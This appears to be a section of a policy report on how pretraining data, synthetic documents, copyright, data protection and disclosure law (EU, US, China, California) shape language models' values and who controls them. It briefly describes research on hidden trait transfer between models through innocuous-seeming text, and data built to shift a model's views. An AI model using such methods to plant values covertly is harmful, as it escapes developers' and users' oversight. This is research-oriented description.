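### What a student learns from its teacher

The US agencies list mostly practical abilities, such as coding, mathematics, legal work and customer service. But a student model trained on an assistant's answers is also trained on what the assistant refuses, how it handles disagreement and which considerations it mentions first. Huxiu notes a concern among American policymakers that the student may gain the assistant's abilities without its safeguards.

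Values can pass from one model to another through text that seems to contain none. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The effect therefore matters most to developers who train a model on outputs from another version of the same model.

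When the generator and the trained model are unrelated, the generator is more likely to influence the trained model through the content of the text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the choice of generator had a substantial effect on the trained model. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both to write its documents and to grade the trained model's answers, so a high score may partly reflect Gemini's own preferences. The control documents, on urban density, reduce this concern but don't remove it.

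*Alignment midtraining for animals* also cites a 2025 study by Haslett and colleagues, which found that Chinese models tend to take American centre-left positions except on subjects that China censors. Distillation could explain this, but so could English web text that American and Chinese developers both use.

The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, so that the responses are less useful for training. A student model might then learn from answers that differ from those ordinary users see, with unknown effects on its values.

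### Does generated text narrow the range of views?

Using several generators, as Tice and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

A developer can ask a model to write from particular perspectives, but the model may reproduce them poorly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people. When a model was told to answer as a member of a demographic group, its answers often resembled what outsiders thought of the group more than what members said. The answers also varied less than people's. An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that language models reflected the opinions of widowed people and those over 65 particularly badly. Newer models may do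 better, but widowed and older people are among those whose experience our developer wanted when it looked for memoirs about dying parents.

Repeated training on generated text can make the loss of diversity worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns from the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models avoid this collapse if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. Legal limits could therefore make synthetic text more harmful to diversity, because a developer that has lost human text would use synthetic text to replace it instead of adding to it. However, the experiments are extreme, since no large developer is likely to replace its whole corpus several times.

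### Does synthetic text make the legal limits unimportant?

Synthetic text avoids nearly all of these legal limits when it is used to teach conduct values, because a developer can write the documents from its own principles, with its own model and fictional characters. A small amount can be effective. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the training text but greatly changed the models' choices. The main threat to this result is technical. Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples in later training could largely override what models had learned from the documents.

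We can learn little about social outlook from that 1%, because the documents all concerned AI systems in difficult situations, the test covered the same subject, and the researchers had already decided what a good answer was. To teach a model how people disagree about inheritance or the care of old parents, a developer needs to know what those people think. It can generate many essays on a view it already knows about, but not on one that its staff have never heard of and its generator hasn't learned.

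The best counterargument is that today's generators were trained on far more text than any new developer could lawfully collect, so their outputs may carry some of the views in that text into a corpus that no longer contains the originals. This would probably work for well-known positions, such as the main arguments about abortion. It is less likely to work for villagers' views of their local hospital, or for opinions formed after the generator's training ended.

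A developer could combine human and synthetic text. For example, it might interview 300 carers who consent to this use, then have a model write many documents from each interview. This would produce a large amount of text based on the carers' views, with much less legal risk than copying memoirs. To test whether a model trained on these documents reflects those views, researchers could train another model on documents generated without the interviews and ask other carers which model's answers better match their own experience.

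## Who decides which values are represented?

The 300 carers who consent to interviews would have very little control over the model trained on their interviews. They could decide whether to take part and what to say, but the developer would choose the questions, the model that turned the answers into documents, the number of documents and all later training.

More parties influence ordinary pretraining text, but the imbalance is similar. Publishers, individuals, courts and regulators can keep text out of a corpus or make it expensive to use, but only the developer sees the whole mixture and sets its proportions.

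### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | Does it act with values in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sources, filters, weights, synthetic documents and later training | Often for conduct values, less often for social outlook |
| Publishers and platforms | Opt-outs, licences, paywalls and terms of access | Mostly to protect income, though state media often want to persuade |
| Individuals | What they post, objections and erasure requests | Sometimes, but one person's text has almost no effect |
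| Courts | Whether a use was lawful, and the remedy | Rarely |
| Data protection regulators | Safeguards, fines and orders to delete | Rarely, since their task is to protect the people a text describes |
| Legislatures and governments | Exceptions, disclosure duties, state media and public archives | Openly in China, and occasionally elsewhere |

Most of these decisions affect representation as a side effect. Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought without deciding how much influence novelists should have on Claude. A platform that sets an opt-out by default for thousands of Czech online shops has probably never considered the shopkeepers' opinions. Developers cause side effects too, for example when a filter meant to remove badly written pages also removes angry ones.

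Developers can partly reverse what publishers and courts do because they act last. Suppose opt-outs cut rural newspapers from 2% of a corpus to 1%. A developer could bring the share back to about 2% by training on the remaining articles twice, although the arguments in the lost articles would still be missing. It could also leave the share at 1% without any publisher or court knowing.

Governments outside China sometimes try to influence models' values directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order concerned the models' answers, so a contractor could try to comply through post-training without changing its pretraining data.

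### China's single list of risks

In the EU and the United States, separate laws cover copyright and personal data, and neither specifies which political opinions a private developer's training text may contain. China regulates copyright, personal data and political content together. It has no single comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, but its central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied to public services such as chatbots since August 2023.

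Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, among other things. It also requires them to prevent discrimination when they select training data. Article 7, which explicitly covers pretraining, requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also work to make their data more truthful, objective and diverse. The measures don't apply to a model that a company or university develops without offering it to the public in mainland China.

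The numerical limits are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted these rules for their own industry.

An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. Training text that contains any of these 29 counts as "illegal and unhealthy". The other two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, concern sensitive services such as medical advice. The standard sets these limits:

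| What the developer checks | Size of the check | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, scanned by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
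| The model's own answers | A test bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |

The limit on sources could narrow the range of views the most, because a developer has to reject the whole of any source that fails it. If reviewers judge that 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles harm the national image, the site fails at 6%, and the corpus also loses the other 9,400 articles, on subjects such as housing, schools and old age. A site that infringes copyright in 6% of its articles fails the same test. Someone who later noticed that both sites were missing could not tell which was excluded for political reasons.

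The limits on filtered data are stricter but still allow a lot of prohibited text. A corpus of a billion documents could pass both checks even if 20 million of them contained something on the list. By comparison, Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers about China with 6,400 articles. Some prohibited opinions could therefore remain in many documents if they were scattered across otherwise acceptable sources.

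Software does much of the filtering. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Keyword filters can't easily distinguish an insult from a complaint about it. The much cruder word list used to filter C4 removed harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, and a Chinese list meant to catch ethnic discrimination could likewise remove what people wrote about experiencing it.

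The standard also bars providers from collecting pages that a site has opted out through robots.txt, and requires a person's separate consent before providers use their sensitive personal information. Read literally, the consent rule would exclude much of the web. Providers that use data from Hong Kong, Taiwan or anywhere else outside mainland China must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

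The column about the health minister could fail on several of these grounds. The newspaper's robots.txt file forbids collection, the minister has not consented, and a reviewer might decide that the column damages her reputation or undermines social stability. A European developer would face similar questions about copyright and personal data, but neither body of law would require it to drop the column for its opinion about hospitals.

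A model that refused to discuss politics would not meet the standard either, because providers must build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs and history. Developers therefore need text from which the model can learn acceptable answers. They can supply this text in pretraining or later.

A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published the translation. In its note on the Standardization Administration of China's standard, CSET says it is unclear how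 enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how this screening affects a model's values. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models tend to lean towards the American centre-left, except on censored subjects. Screening would be expected to produce this pattern if it removed only particular political views, but post-training and filters on the model's answers could also produce it. To isolate the effect of screening, a researcher would have to train one model on the text before screening and another on the text after it, then compare them before post-training, but only the developers have both versions of the text.

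### What can outsiders learn about a corpus?

Article 19 of the Chinese central government's measures requires providers to explain the sources of their training data to regulators during inspections, and requires the regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. The EU and California instead require developers to tell the public about their training data.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe data from users and other models. For scraped text, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied, though smaller companies may list fewer. Developers also state whether they have licences from rightholders, but need not name the rightholders.

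A researcher could use a list of domains to study social outlook by matching it with ratings of news outlets, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for a public dataset, to see which kinds of large publisher were missing. But the list omits small sites, such as a village forum or a Gaelic news service, that may be the only source of a view. It also doesn't show how often the developer repeated each source in training.

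California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its current wording is in the State of California's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), which lists twelve items for a developer to post on its website. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- whether the datasets contain protected works or personal information
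- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence by federal bodies are exempt.

The item about cleaning could reveal an attempt to shape values, because a developer that filtered out text about treacherous AI systems would have to give some explanation for doing so. The item about synthetic data reveals less, because the developer must disclose whether it used any but can choose whether to explain its purpose. Shen and colleagues describe this duty more broadly than the statute does. The law therefore requires the least disclosure about synthetic data, the method that had the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

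Companies have interpreted the duty loosely. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI had posted a short document that names broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. In an equally brief statement covering all its generative AI services, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but even its summary was too general for creators to tell whether their work was included. The legislature had made this easier when, after industry objections, it amended the bill to require "a high-level summary" of the datasets instead of "a description" and to let developers give sizes as ranges.

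xAI, the maker of Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law. Its complaint argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information, or "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

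In March 2026, a trial judge refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law for xAI while the case continued. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so xAI still had to comply. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

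Both sides have a reasonable point about secrecy. As xAI says, a rival could learn something from a detailed list of sources. But CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a campaign group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that people need such information as citizens as well as consumers, because AI systems increasingly affect what they read. Twelve general items seem unlikely to reveal much of commercial value, but because they are so general, citizens also learn little from them.

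Lawsuits can force more detailed disclosure, but only to the other side and only about the works in dispute, and it may still be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing at which copyright owners pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge called the idea that Meta had used only those nine "rather fanciful".

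### Would disclosure make a model less biased?

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency alone can't produce an unbiased model, because "a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary" for one. They did not test this claim, but several experiments support it.

A developer probably does not need a representative corpus, because it can correct a model later with synthetic documents, as Tice and colleagues did, or with human feedback. Enough feedback largely closed a gap in values between Christian and colleagues' reward models. A representative corpus would also not be sufficient, since later training can override what a model learned from its corpus, as it did in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

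The evidence for social outlook is weaker. None of these experiments began with a corpus that represented a population's moral or political views, and it isn't obvious what such a corpus would contain. If a tenth of a village writes nine tenths of its forum posts, even a corpus with every post represents the villagers badly. Someone has to decide whom the corpus should represent before anyone can measure whether it does, and neither disclosure law specifies whom.

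Disclosure is still useful to people who investigate models. Researchers could compare OLMo 3's political positions with its training data only because its developer had published the data. They can't do the same for most commercial models. A researcher who wants to know whether rural opinion is underrepresented needs a large random sample, whereas our columnist only needs to know whether her own article is in the data. Shen and colleagues found no current disclosure policy that gives individuals that answer, and they say that fully checking data quality often takes more access than the law requires.

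Their comparison with food labels explains why better rules might still disappoint. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Checking a corpus is harder than testing food, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. Developers also have little reason to be open. A violation of California's unfair competition law carries a penalty of up to $2,500, while admitting to using a particular book may invite a copyright claim worth far more.

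Warnings can also become meaningless if everyone gives them. After the US added sesame to the allergens that food labels must declare, companies listed it as an ingredient in more products, since listing too much is less risky than listing too little. A statement that datasets "may include" copyrighted and personal material is similarly safe for developers and uninformative for users. Even a precise label would change developers' behaviour only if users could switch to a model trained on different data, but most leading models are trained on much the same web data.

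### What practitioners and the public want

A survey suggests that AI practitioners are more likely than the public to think companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour and 64% against, compared with 4% and 90% among the public.

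The researchers recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey exchange site. Most respondents were European, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. The percentages therefore don't describe any country's population, and people who dislike AI companies may have been more willing to answer. But the gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance.

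Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may benefit from easier access to data, while members of the public worry about their jobs. Practitioners may also know better how hard it is to contact millions of owners. Even so, twice as many practitioners opposed the practice as supported it, yet most large developers follow it. A change of opinion among engineers might therefore have little effect on what their employers do.

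The answers about permission don't show what respondents would do if a developer asked them for it. Some of the 90% might gladly agree, with or without payment. The question also didn't mention that asking every owner would leave the model with less data from people who are hard to reach. Someone who wants every owner to be asked might hesitate if they knew this.

### Proposals for sharing control

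A legislature could **widen the exceptions to copyright for uses that benefit the public**. It might let a developer train on protected works despite an opt-out if the developer opened its corpus to auditors and showed which missing views the works added. This would go further than Levendowski's fair use argument because it would attach conditions to the benefit. It would also override the refusals that most of the survey's respondents want developers to respect. Someone would have to judge what counts as a benefit, and a government could use that power to favour its own outlook. The Chinese central government's measures encourage AI content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". That wording resembles a public benefit test, but in practice it gives officials a lot of discretion.

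Under **collective bargaining**, owners keep the right to refuse but use it together. An organisation like Denmark's can include local newspapers that no developer would approach separately. In theory it could also bargain over representation, for instance by requiring a minimum share of regional titles in the Danish text. A developer would probably resist such a term more than a higher fee, because the publishers would need to inspect the training mixture to enforce it. Competition law may forbid independent publishers or freelancers from setting terms together unless the legislature exempts them. The organisation would also speak for owners, whose main interest is income, and their readers would have no vote.

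The contents of a **public corpus** would depend less on who can afford a lawyer. A national library could collect text from every region and period, clear the rights once, and offer the result to all developers. Norway's national library already has most of the material for such a corpus, and the Chinese measures also promote public training data platforms. Control would pass to librarians and the ministries that fund them, who have their own blind spots and may come under political pressure. A board independent of the government, like those that oversee some public broadcasters, would reduce that risk. But no developer would have to use the corpus, and one that did could give it very little weight in training.

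Communities can keep control of their data, as Te Hiku Media does with Māori recordings, though this gives them little influence over large commercial models. Representatives can also disagree with the people they represent. For example, if a church council controls a village's archive, the archive may contain few posts by villagers who left the church.

The remaining proposal, **public participation in writing a model's principles**, doesn't require control over existing text. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias against social groups in tests and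 performed about as well as the other on language and mathematics.

However, the two models had similar political leanings. The experiment used the principles in post-training, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer generated a large set of pretraining documents from them. Still, the result fits the evidence that principles are better suited to values about conduct than to social outlook. A thousand people are more likely to agree on whether an assistant should admit its mistakes than on what children owe their parents, and a procedure that keeps only widely supported statements will drop the contested ones.

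Participants would also depend on the company, which would choose whom to invite, how to phrase the questions and whether to adopt the result, and would control the later training. In a stronger version, an independent body would run the process, publish both the principles and the documents generated from them, and test the finished model against the principles. Of these proposals, that one would give ordinary people the most influence over the model's conduct with the least legal difficulty. To influence its social outlook, people would still need their own writing in the corpus, and a public corpus with independent selection looks like the most promising way to include it.

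### Does consent give a person a say?

Suppose the developer asks our columnist for permission and she agrees, because she wants models to understand what village hospitals mean to old people. Her consent allows the use but doesn't determine what the model learns from it. The developer could follow her column with a comment calling it one-sided, much as Minder and colleagues inserted comments into ordinary text. It could also use the column as an example of partisan writing for the assistant to avoid. Post-training could then teach the model to describe hospital closures neutrally. None of this would necessarily breach a licence that permits training.

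If she refuses, the model can still learn about the closures from the ministry's press releases, but if many people who share her outlook also refuse, that outlook is mostly removed from the training data. The law gives people several ways to withhold their text but almost no way to require a developer to include it.

Requiring consent also gives influence to the wrong people if the aim is to let those affected by a model shape its values. A villager who has never published anything may ask a chatbot whether to move her mother into a care home. She has no text to license or withdraw, so copyright law gives her no say in what the model is trained on. Data protection law protects information about her but gives her no right to have her opinions included.

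Consent is still worthwhile. It can bring writers payment, prevent unwelcome uses of people's words and keep private matters private. A contract could even give a contributor some influence if it let her see how the developer labelled her text and withdraw it from future training when she objected. Developers might accept such terms for a few hundred interviews, but probably not for the billions of pages in a web crawl.
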